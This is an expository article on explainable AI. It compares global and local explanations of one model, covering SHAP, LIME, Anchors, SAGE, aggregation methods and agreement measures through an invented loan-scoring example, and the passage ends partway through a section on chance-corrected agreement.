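# Agreement between global and local explanations of the same model

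## Global explanations, local explanations and why people compare them

Explainable AI research produces descriptions of how machine-learning models behave, for people who cannot work this out from the model itself. A global explanation describes how a trained model behaves over a whole population of inputs, while a local explanation describes why the model gave its output for one input. Banks and hospitals may want both for the same model, and someone then has to compare them.

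Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. The analysts' report on the whole model ranks income as the most important feature and postcode far down the list. A rejected applicant asks why, and the explanation of that refusal ranks postcode first and income near the bottom. Is something wrong with the report, the explanation or the model?

When a global and a local explanation of the same model disagree, one of them may be wrong, but the mismatch alone doesn't establish that. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that features that matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) examined a model of the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of loan records, and found that a combination of three attributes (covering debtors, job and foreign status) strongly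 supported one prediction, although the combination's global importance was not high. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, explained a model of mortality risk built on 14,407 people and found that some measurements with low importance overall were extremely important for specific individuals.

People compare the two kinds of explanation partly because different readers want different things. According to *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), developers use global explanations to debug and audit, while people affected by a decision often find local ones more intuitive. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to act as a bank's in-house legal consultant and showed each of them one global explanation of a credit model and two local explanations of a rejected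 application. The experts complained that the global plot contained nothing about the customer, and they preferred the local explanations, though at least one suggested combining the two. The study collected only nine questionnaires and six interviews, so its results are no more than informed opinions, but State and colleagues call for more work on global and local explanations in combination.

Readers also move from one kind of explanation to the other without noticing. Earlier research found that users turned local explanations into unsupported beliefs about the whole model. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about local explanations of a credit model and found a related habit. When participants wanted information that an explanation did not contain, they often made up a plausible assumption and reasoned from it. Access to further explanations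 on a dashboard did not reliably correct these assumptions. In an online study with 316 participants, it helped to point out what the first explanation could not support and then supply another that could. So a bank that simply provides both kinds of explanation may not clear anything up.

Some researchers who build explanation tools treat the mismatch as a defect to fix. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) points out that local and global explanations may be inconsistent when separate models supply them. In *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*, Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) trained a readable global model on features they built from the local explanations, so that the two would match more often.

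### What makes an explanation local

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, such as a credit score. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as income, postcode or number of late payments. An explainer is a method that produces an explanation of a trained model. Many explainers run the model on chosen inputs and use only the outputs, so they can explain any model without access to its internals.

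*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) treats "global" and "local" as relative terms. If explanation $E$ accounts for a set of facts $D$, and explanation $E'$ accounts for a set $D'$, then $E'$ is local relative to $E$ if and only if $D'$ is a subset of $D$. For example, Newton's law of gravitation, together with the planets' masses and distances, explains the forces between every pair of planets. A version of the law restricted to Earth explains only the forces between Earth and each other planet, so it is local relative to the full law. The paper's second example is an imagined neural network that has learned to return the absolute value of its input. The function $h(x) = |x|$ explains all the network's outputs. The simpler function $f(x) = x$ explains the outputs for positive inputs, where it is exactly right, but it is wrong for an input of −1.

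On this definition the same explanation can be local in one comparison and global in another. A set of rules that covers all applicants under 25 is local relative to a description of the whole model and global relative to the explanation of one 22-year-old's refusal. Explanations of this middle size, which cover a defined part of the input space, are regional explanations. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) states a similar idea geometrically. There, a global explanation is a simple model that approximates $f$ well over the whole region in which people mean to use it. A local explanation is a simple model that approximates $f$ well on a ball of radius $r$ around one input $x^*$:

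$$B_r(x^*) = \{x \in X \mid d(x, x^*) \le r\}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between inputs. When $r is large enough for the ball to cover the whole region, the local explanation becomes a global one. The definition does not specify how large $r$ should be.

The subset definition works best when both explanations account for the model's outputs. It works less well with some popular global explainers, which explain something else, such as the model's accuracy. A single output, such as one refusal, is not a subset of an accuracy figure, so comparing a local explanation with one of these global explanations requires a translation step first.

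### The main explainers

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

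SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Start from the model's average output. Reveal the applicant's features one at a time, note how far the expected output moves at each step, and average each feature's movement over every possible order of revealing. The resulting contributions $\phi_i$ add up exactly to the gap between the average output $\phi_0$ and the output for this input:

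$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i$$

If the model is linear and its features are independent of one another, the procedure reduces to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Invented figures can reproduce the bank's puzzle. Suppose each extra €1,000 of income adds 2 points to the score, and an address in one particular district, home to 5% of applicants, subtracts 40. Average income is €40,000, and applicants' incomes differ from it by €10,000 on average. The refused applicant earns €39,000 and lives in the district, so income contributes 2 × (39 − 40) = −2 points and postcode contributes −40 × (1 − 0.05) = −38. Across all applicants, the average absolute contribution is 20 points for income but only 3.8 for postcode, because postcode moves most people's scores by only 2 points. Postcode therefore ranks first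 for this applicant and income ranks first overall, and both rankings are correct descriptions of the same model.

The average in that calculation depends on a choice of reference, and that choice can change the explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that split one output into contributions from the features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that every such method measures against a reference, such as a row of zeros, the population mean or a sample of real records. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes an application whose main reason for an unfavourable score changed with the credit profiles chosen for comparison, although the applicant's record and the model stayed the same.

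*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for an if-then rule that explains a prediction, instead of giving each feature a number. Inputs that satisfy the rule get the same prediction with high probability, whatever their other features. For the refused applicant, the rule might be "district X and income below €45,000". The rule starts from one case but covers everyone who satisfies it, so its reach is regional. The method requires dividing continuous features such as income into ranges, and the Alan Turing Institute cautions that this can create arbitrary thresholds.

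Permutation importance is probably the easiest global explanation to picture. It shuffles one column of the dataset, so that each applicant gets somebody else's postcode, and records how far the model's accuracy falls. A large fall means that the model relies heavily on that feature. The size of the fall doesn't show whether a high income helps or hurts an applicant.

*Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced partial dependence, which does show the direction of a feature's effect. For income, an analyst sets every applicant's income to €20,000, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the model's outputs. The analyst repeats this for €21,000, €22,000 and so on, then plots the averages. The curve can mislead when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another, because the average can stay flat while some applicants' scores rise and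 others fall.

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree or a set of rules, that imitates the complex one. Erasmus and colleagues describe how to train a tree as a surrogate. They generate inputs, run the complex model on them, and train the tree on the inputs and outputs. The tree therefore learns to predict what the model does, which may differ from what borrowers do. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is an if-then rule. A tree can approximate a neural network arbitrarily closely, but close approximations of useful networks tend to be very large, and a tree with thousands of branches explains little. LIME partly avoids this problem because its linear model, which is also a surrogate, only has to imitate the complex model near one input.

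| Explainer | Scope | Output | What it answers about the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Local | Signed numbers | Which features raise or lower the score among applications similar to this one? |
| SHAP | Local | Signed numbers with a fixed sum | What moved this score away from the average? |
| Anchors | Local | A rule | Which facts about this applicant are enough for a refusal? |
| Permutation importance | Global | Unsigned numbers | How much accuracy depends on postcode? |
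| Partial dependence | Global | A curve | How does the average score change as income rises? |
| Surrogate tree or rule set | Global | Rules | Which short set of rules reproduces most of the decisions? |

### When two explainers are really different

Explainers are heterogeneous to the degree that they differ in scope, form of output or underlying method. A surrogate tree and SHAP differ in all three. LIME and SHAP share a scope and a form of output, and their methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's linear fit returns the SHAP values under a particular weighting of the altered copies of the input.

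Averaged SHAP is the case most likely to confuse. As in the bank calculation above, Lundberg and colleagues average the size of each feature's SHAP value over every person in a dataset. The resulting bar chart looks much like permutation importance, and it is global in scope with unsigned numbers. But the method is still SHAP, and a systematic error in the local values will usually carry over into the average. State and colleagues, whose legal experts saw a global and a local SHAP plot, acknowledge that one could call these a single method with two explanations. A bank that checks local SHAP against averaged SHAP is likewise using one method at two scopes. The average also loses information, because a rare large effect and a common small one can produce bars of equal length, so Lundberg and colleagues also plot every person as a separate dot.

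### Agreement, faithfulness and trust

Checking whether two explanations agree requires a measure of similarity but no knowledge of the model. Even local explainers disagree with one another so often that researchers have named this the disagreement problem.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does, and only a check against the model can show whether it does. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) builds one such check on the idea that an explanation should be enough, on its own, to predict the model's output, a property it calls "consistency". If an explainer gives the same explanation for one applicant whom the model approves and another whom it rejects, that explanation cannot account for the difference. Pedapati and colleagues, however, use "consistency" for a match between local explanations and a global model, and Lundberg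 and Lee use it for a third property.

People's trust in an explanation has at least two parts. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. More trust isn't always better. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust in visual explanations of biased models. This is roughly what one would hope for if readers had understood that the model was unfair. More trust is warranted when the explanation is more faithful.

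Almost any combination of answers to these questions is possible. The bank's two rankings disagree, yet both are faithful. Two explainers that both omit postcode will agree with each other about a model that relies on it. An applicant may find either explanation convincing without being able to check it.

This discussion concerns explanations of one fixed model, since explanations of different models can differ simply because the models do. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) ranked the features of three loan models and found that the applicant's FICO credit score came first in two and the loan amount came first in the third. It also measured importance differently for each model, so we can't tell from the rankings alone whether the difference came from the models or the measures. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) deliberately compares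 explanations across equally accurate models and finds that where they agree more, they also tend to be closer to the process that generated the data. That finding concerns what people can learn about the world from models. Whether the bank's report and its refusal letter correctly describe the same model is a separate question, which a second model would not help answer.

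## Putting a global and a local explanation on a common scale

The bank's report ranks features across all applicants, while the refusal letter splits one applicant's score into contributions from each feature. To check whether the two agree, analysts must convert one into the form of the other. They do this in four main ways: they average many local explanations into a global one, read a global explanation at a single input, pick a few local explanations to represent the rest, or turn a global statement into a prediction about local explanations and test it. Each conversion loses information, and that loss can look like disagreement.

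### Averaging local explanations

An attribution is a list of each feature's contribution to one output. To get a global explanation from attributions, an analyst computes one for every record in a dataset and averages them feature by feature. If $\phi_i(x)$ is the contribution of feature $i$ for input $x$, the usual candidates are the signed mean, the mean absolute value and the mean square:

$$E[\phi_i(x)], \qquad E|\phi_i(x)|, \qquad E[\phi_i(x)^2]$$

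*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes a global Shapley value that averages the signed local values, weighting each input by how often it occurs. With SHAP, each applicant's contributions sum to the difference between that applicant's score and the average. These differences cancel across the population, so the signed means of all the features must sum to zero. In a linear model with independent features, each signed mean is zero, even for a feature that moves everybody's score.

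Averaged SHAP charts normally use absolute values, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) states that scientists routinely discard features with small averages. *φ-Table* (2025) objects that the usual ranking omits direction, uncertainty and any indication of how faithful or stable the attributions were.

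*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measured some of this loss on features inside a language model. Local SHAP values tracked the features' causal importance much better than the global average did, with scores of 0.41 and −0.27 in the linear version of the experiment. But much of this advantage came from distinguishing features that were active in the example from those that were not. Among active features only, local values no longer ranked importance better than the global average (0.20 against 0.29), though they still did better on the direction of effects.

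Each of LIME's local models typically uses only a few features, so combining them involves further choices. *NormLime* (2019) converts the weights in each local model to relative weights, then averages a feature's relative weights over only the local models that use it. A feature that carries 90% of the weight in one local model out of a hundred and appears in no other scores 0.9 under this scheme, compared with 0.009 under a plain average over all hundred. *GLEAMS* (2024) divides the input space into boxes, fits a linear model in each, and takes a weighted average of the absolute values of the coefficients.

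Some local models also imitate the classifier more closely than others. The master's thesis *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas* (Zokaitytė, 2025) gave these models more weight when aggregating LIME explanations, which made the global result more stable and brought it closer to the reference importances. Another scheme, which estimated the whole distribution of each feature's weights, had the best rank correlation (0.91) but did worse on other measures, so the thesis found no single best way to average.

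Averaging local explanations over many sentences may not remove the quirks of individual explainers. In *From large language models to small logic programs*, Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) compared seven local explainers on nine text datasets and found that most of their totals were only loosely correlated. They had reasoned that explainers may differ on one sentence, but their totals over many sentences should converge because they all describe the same model.

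### Averaging contributions to the error

Permutation importance and similar global measures concern a model's accuracy, so averaged contributions to its output are not quite their counterpart. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which divides up accuracy instead. It starts from a loss $\ell$, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared error. Let $f_S$ be the model's expected output when it has access only to the features in a set $S$, and let $Y$ be the true outcome. The predictive power of $S$ is the amount by which these features reduce the average loss, compared with giving everyone the average prediction:

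$$v(S) = E[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - E[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)]$$

SAGE then divides the whole model's predictive power among the features by SHAP's rule, averaging each feature's contribution over every order of adding them. This averaging matters when features overlap. If an analyst instead retrained the model without one feature at a time, two perfectly correlated features would both look useless, because each can replace the other.

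Covert and colleagues showed that averaging each record's SHAP values of the loss gives the SAGE values. SAGE therefore has an exact local counterpart, but it explains the model's error on a record, whereas the refusal letter explains the applicant's score. If the refused applicant would have repaid, postcode made the prediction worse by lowering the score by 38 points, which counts against postcode in SAGE. The bank will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can't compute the local counterpart for them.

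When the outcomes are known, the unaveraged values can be very useful for finding faults. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures last. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but a plot of one room's contribution to the loss over time showed when it began.

SAGE also depends on masking, the way an explainer simulates the absence of a feature. Its formal definition fills in missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones, so a feature that the model ignores can get credit through correlation. If the bank's table lists income in both euros and dollars and the model uses only the euro column, the two columns get equal SAGE values. Covert and colleagues think this may sometimes be desirable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable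 Importance Measures* (2025) counts it as a failure to meet a minimal requirement. The practical algorithm draws missing values without regard to the known ones, which brings the scores closer to how the model works.

### A feature that rarely matters but matters a lot

The choice of average can reverse a ranking even when nothing else is in dispute. Consider the model

$$f(x) = 10x_1 + x_2$$

where $x_1$ equals 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The model is purely additive, so neither feature changes the effect of the other. The SHAP values are $\phi_1 = 10(x_1 - 0.01)$ and $\phi_2 = x_2$. When $x_1 = 1$, it contributes 9.9, while $x_2$ contributes 1 in size. In the other 99% of cases $x_1$ contributes only −0.1. Over the population,

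$$E|\phi_1| = 0.01 \times 9.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.198, \qquad E|\phi_2| = 1$$

$$E[\phi_1^2] = 0.01 \times 98.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.99, \qquad E[\phi_2^2] = 1$$

In the rare cases, $x_1$ matters about ten times as much as $x_2$, but in the global ranking by absolute value, $x_2$ matters about five times as much as $x_1$. The same explainer gives opposite rankings at the two levels, even when computed exactly on a very simple model. If the global ranking uses squares instead of absolute values, the two features nearly tie. SAGE with squared error gives the same near-tie if the true outcomes equal the model's output plus random noise.

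| Summary | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of SHAP value in a case with $x_1 = 1$ | 9.9 | 1 | $x_1$ |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Mean absolute value | 0.198 | 1 | $x_2$ |
| Mean square | 0.99 | 1 | $x_2$, barely |
| SAGE, squared error | 0.99 | 1 | $x_2$, barely |
| Maximum absolute value | 9.9 | 1 | $x_1$ |
| Average absolute slope, as in GLEAMS | 10 | 1 | $x_1$ |

By default, SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, which draws a dot for every person, orders features by mean absolute value. Its documentation says this order emphasizes broad average impact over rare, large effects, and offers the maximum as an alternative. Switching to the maximum in the example above moves $x_1$ from last place to first.

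### Reading a global explanation at one input

An analyst can also convert a global explanation into a local one by reading a partial dependence curve at the applicant's value and subtracting the average output. In the example, the curve for $x_1$ has a height of 10 at $x_1 = 1$ and the average output is 0.1, so the difference is 9.9, exactly the SHAP value. The two match for any additive model, provided that SHAP draws missing values without regard to the known ones. In the bank's model, the income curve at €39,000 is 2 points below the average score and the postcode curve at the applicant's district is 38 points below it, as in the refusal letter.

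The match does not hold when features interact. *VINE* (2019) describes individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate line for each person and so show the variation that is lost in the average.

Rules are easier to apply to a single input. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) notes that if a global explanation is a list of alternative rules, a rule that the input satisfies can serve as the local explanation. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an example from a set of loan records. All 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving burden (roughly, the share of available credit in use) above 73 received a prediction of high risk. This rule explains one applicant's prediction and also holds for the other 699 people.

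Rules that start from a single case often lack this property. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) found that rules from Anchors and other methods often had exceptions in the data, meaning records that satisfied the rule but got the opposite outcome. Anchors allows exceptions because it only requires a rule to hold with high probability. If length doesn't matter, it is trivial to write a rule with no exceptions by fixing every feature at the applicant's exact value. With $n$ features, that takes $2n$ conditions, an upper and a lower limit for each, and the rule describes hardly anyone else. But short rules without exceptions can be hard to find.

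*On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) describes the usual global reading of a surrogate tree, in which features count as important if they appear high in the tree and often. For one applicant, the analyst follows the applicant's path from the root to a leaf and considers only the features on that path.

Crediting each feature on the path with the change in expected output at its split makes the credit depend on the order of the splits. Suppose a model returns 1 only if two yes/no features are both "yes", and each is "yes" half the time. For an input where both are "yes", the expected output starts at 0.25, rises to 0.5 after the first split and to 1 after the second. The feature at the root gets 0.25 and the other gets 0.5, although they play the same role in the model. SHAP averages over both orders and gives each 0.375. Lundberg and colleagues showed that the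 path method has this bias in general, giving less credit to splits near the root of such trees.

A surrogate can also be wrong about the applicant in question. If the tree approves an applicant the model refuses, the path explains a decision the model didn't make, so the analyst should compare the two outputs before reading the path. GLEAMS carries a related risk. Its local explanation, the coefficients in the applicant's box, comes from the same surrogate as its global one, so comparing the two may not reveal a flaw in that surrogate.

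### Replacing many local explanations with a few

Averaging local explanations mixes people whom the model treats differently. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) instead keeps a few of the local explanations. It starts from the idea that many of them are redundant, because an explanation fitted to one input often works about as well for its neighbours.

The method needs local explanations that can make predictions, such as small linear models. It generates several hundred of them, $g_1, \dots, g_m$, and tests every one on every input in the dataset, recording how far its prediction is from the complex model's. An explanation covers an input if this error is no larger than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. The coverage of a set $S$ of explanations is the share of the $n$ inputs that at least one member covers:

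$$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\left\{ j : \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)) \le \varepsilon \right\}\right|$$

Finding the best set of a given size is computationally hard, so the algorithm is greedy. It repeatedly adds the explanation that covers the most inputs not yet covered. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and in Seppäläinen and colleagues' experiments the coverage was usually close to the optimum. Other versions minimise the average error, or balance error against coverage.

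In a synthetic dataset with four clusters, each following its own linear formula, the selected explanations closely matched the four formulas. On many of the twelve datasets, about five explanations approximated the complex model as well as a full set of 500 did. The method also matched or beat other ways to condense local explanations, including submodular pick, the selection procedure introduced with LIME. But on a dataset of adult incomes, a single linear model for everyone approximated the complex model better on new data than even the full sets of local linear models did, although it covered only about 60% of the inputs.

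An analyst can compare the bank's report with five explanations instead of 500, and can look up which of the five applies to the refused applicant. However, the selected explanations can be wrong for rare cases. In the example above, the explanation "the output is $x_2$" is exactly right for 99% of inputs and wrong by 10 for the rest, yet its coverage of 99% would look excellent. A mismatch between an applicant's own explanation and the selected one also proves little, since several different explanations may predict the same score within the tolerance.

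*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* merges explanations rather than choosing among them. It fits a linear model around each input and penalises differences between the linear models of related inputs. Without the penalty, the result is ordinary LIME. As the penalty grows, neighbouring explanations merge into group explanations and finally into a single global one. Together they form a tree, with the local explanations as leaves and the global one as the root. An analyst can follow one input's explanation up the tree and see where its details disappear. In data on pump failures at 2,500 wells, the method separated two groups of wells with the same type of pump, and experts recognised that the two groups' pumps came from different manufacturers.

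### Testing a global statement against local attributions

People often form a global view by generalising informally from a few local explanations. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) introduces a way to test such views. In its main example, a language model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and SHAP gives each word a contribution. In one review, "memorable" gets 0.48 and "for" gets −0.02. A reader might conclude from these values that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores common function words.

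ExSum turns such a conclusion into a rule with two parts. One part specifies which words the rule applies to, and the other specifies a range in which their attributions should fall. Three measures then describe the rule:

- **Coverage** is the share of all words in the data to which the rule applies.
- **Validity** is the share of those words whose attributions really fall in the predicted range.
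- **Sharpness** is, roughly, the probability that a randomly chosen attribution would fall outside the range. A wide range is easy to satisfy and so has low sharpness.

The rule "words more positive than *memorable* have attributions between 0.48 and 1" covers 1.6% of words. Its sharpness is 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1%, so it is almost always wrong. To reach 90% validity, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which cut sharpness to 28.6%. The claim about function words did better, but only 64% of them had attributions between −0.05 and 0.05.

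Looking at more examples helped less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues simulated an analyst who generalises in several ways from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. With ten explanations, only one of the resulting rules exceeded 80% validity. They then spent about three hours writing nine rules that together covered every word. On new data these rules reached 89.4% validity, but their ranges were so wide that random attributions would have satisfied them about 75% of the time.

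The same test works on the bank's report. Suppose an analyst takes postcode's low rank to mean that postcode moves a score by at most 3 points. This claim holds for the 95% of applicants who live outside the penalised district, for whom postcode adds 2 points. It fails for the other 5%, including the applicant who complained. A validity of 95% is more informative than a rank because it comes with a list of exceptions. However, the test compares the claim only with attributions, not with the model itself, so a rule can describe SHAP's output perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

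### When a difference is a contradiction

Two explanations contradict each other if no single model could make both of them true. The opposite rankings in the worked example don't contradict each other, since one model produced both. A difference in ranking between the global and local levels is therefore not enough to show a contradiction.

Averages rule out very little about any one case. If the mean absolute contribution of $x_1$ is 0.198, then absolute contributions of 9.9 or more can occur in at most 0.198 / 9.9 = 2% of cases. One such case is not surprising, but if a tenth of all cases had contributions that large, there would have to be a mistake.

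Claims about every input are much easier to refute. A single low-risk prediction for someone who meets both conditions of the 700-person rule would refute that rule. The clearest contradiction is between a global claim that the model never uses a feature and a faithful local attribution that shows the model using it. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) make this precise in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* for models with yes/no features and a yes/no output. They call a feature necessary for an input if changing that feature alone could flip the output, and they prove that every feature is either necessary for at least one input or redundant for all of them. A feature that decides one case in a million therefore counts as used. A feature that plays no part in one decision may still matter in others, so a local explanation can omit it without contradicting a global claim that the model uses it.

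When a global and a local explanation seem to contradict each other, both need checking, because a feature can have an average SHAP value of zero and still affect the model's output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed an example with ring-shaped data, in which the model's output depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP combines values from different records, so it also runs the model on points off the ring, where the model's behaviour can cancel out the feature's contribution. To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data independently, then compute and average the SHAP values on the shuffled table. They proved that a feature with a small average on this table has little effect and can safely be discarded.

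Local explanations can also mislead. *Regional Explanations* (2026) shows that SHAP and LIME can both credit irrelevant features, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. Suppose the bank's model considers postcode only for applicants under 25. Changing a 40-year-old's postcode would never change the score. But SHAP averages over the orders in which features can be revealed, including those where postcode comes before age, and in those orders the postcode changes the expected score. The 40-year-old's letter would therefore list a contribution from postcode, which would appear to conflict with a correct regional explanation that the model ignores postcode for people aged 25 or over.

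The bank can often settle such a dispute by changing the postcode in the applicant's record and running the model again. If the score changes, the model uses postcode, whatever either explainer reported. If the score stays the same for every possible postcode, postcode alone can't change this applicant's score, but it may still affect other people's. Proving that a feature never matters to anyone is much harder. Bassan and colleagues showed that this can be done efficiently for decision trees, but for neural networks the problem belongs to a class with no known method that is fast in every case.

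## How agreement is measured, and how much of it is found

Once two explanations are in the same form, an analyst can measure how well they match, but must first decide what counts as a match. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used local explainers in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

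Twenty-one of them saw a conflict when explanations had different top features, 19 when the top features had opposite signs, and 18 when the top features were in a different order. Sixteen also looked at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost nobody compared the values themselves, and all but one considered values from different explainers, such as LIME and SHAP, not directly comparable.

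### Six measures, tried on one refusal

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only each explanation's top $k$ features, ranked by size regardless of sign:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that the two lists have in common, $|T_a \cap T_b| / k$, where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists.
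- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two work on any set of features that the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and there are $d$ features without ties, then

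$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

To try these out, suppose the bank's model also uses late payments, debt and age. The bank explains the refusal with SHAP and with a second local explainer, and compares both with its report on the whole model. The figures are again invented.

| Feature | SHAP for the refusal | Second local explainer | Bank's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | −38 (1st) | negative (2nd) | 4th |
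| Late payments | −12 (2nd) | negative (1st) | 2nd |
| Debt | +6 (3rd) | negative (3rd) | 3rd |
| Income | −2 (4th) | negative (5th) | 1st |
| Age | +1 (5th) | positive (4th) | 5th |

Postcode and income each move three places between the SHAP ranking and the report's, and the other three features keep their ranks, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (9 + 9) / (5 × 24) = 0.1. The last column of the next table gives the average score for two random rankings with random signs.

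| Measure | SHAP and second explainer | SHAP and report | Two random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Rank agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement, top 3 | 0.67 | no signs | 0.30 |
| Signed rank agreement, top 3 | 0 | no signs | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

By most measures, the two local explanations are close to each other and far from the report. By rank agreement, however, SHAP is closer to the report than to the second explainer. SHAP and the report both happen to rank late payments second and debt third, while the second explainer swaps SHAP's top two features, which removes two of the three possible matches. Reporting only one of these measures can therefore make the same explanations look similar or different, depending on which one is chosen.

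The two sign measures can't be used when the global explanation is a list of unsigned importances, such as permutation importance or averaged SHAP. Partial dependence has a direction, but the analyst has to read it at the applicant's own value. The bank's income curve slopes upwards, yet income contributes −2 to this refusal because the applicant earns slightly less than average. Comparing the slope with the contribution would record a false disagreement. With three or more possible outputs, signs also depend on the class. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for viewing several explainers side by side, needs a separate chart for each class in a three-class weather problem, but not in a two-class credit problem.

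If the global explanation is a set of rules, it may have no ranking either. An analyst could count how many rules mention each feature, but *XALIGN* cautions that these counts show how much the model relies on a feature to separate the classes, whereas attributions show how far the feature moves a prediction. It is probably safest just to check whether the rule for this applicant uses the features that the local explanation marks as important, though this is the crudest comparison.

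### Distances

Some measures take into account the sizes of the attributions, which the data scientists preferred to ignore. Shapash's *Building confidence on explainability methods* documents a software tool that averages the distance between each pair of explainers' explanations over a dataset. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.

Distances make sense only on a common scale, and a global explanation usually has to be converted to it separately. One option is to drop the signs and divide each list by its total, so that every feature has a share of the importance. In the example, postcode has 64% of the importance in the refusal. If the report's averages are 20 points for income, 9 for late payments, 7 for debt, 3.8 for postcode and 2 for age, postcode has only 9% there. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of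 shares is 0.55, which means that 55% of the importance would have to move between features for the two lists to match.

Scores on a common scale can still measure different quantities. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* points out that LIME counts a feature as important if small changes to it alter the output, while SHAP compares the feature's value with a reference. A feature can therefore determine a prediction and still get a low LIME score if small changes to it don't affect the output.

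Distances and rankings can also tell opposite stories. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, on the same models and inputs. They compared each pair of runs with a baseline from randomised explanations. On a large set of loan records and a neural network of the transformer type, the share of pairs that exceeded the baseline for Euclidean distance rounded to 0%, which looks very stable. But 49% exceeded the baseline for changes in the top three features. When several features have nearly equal attributions, a tiny change in size is enough to reorder them. (The two baselines come from different random models, so the contrast is less exact than the percentages suggest.)

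*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the prediction model fixed and divided a continuous feature, age, into ranges. In one condition, 94% of cases had a large change in SHAP attribution without any change in predicted class, while the importance rankings barely changed. An analyst can compare ranks to check whether a refusal letter would list the same reasons, but needs a distance measure to check whether postcode lowered the applicant's score by 38 points or 20.

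### Subtracting chance

The report and the refusal share two of their top three features, which is close to what chance would produce. If an explainer picked its top $k$ features at random from $d$, each feature in the other list would have a $k/d$ chance of being among them, so the expected feature agreement would be $k/d$. For two top-3 lists, this is 60% with 5 features and 6% with 50.

The standard correction subtracts the expected score and rescales, so that 0 means chance and 1 still means a perfect match:

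$$A_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{A - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

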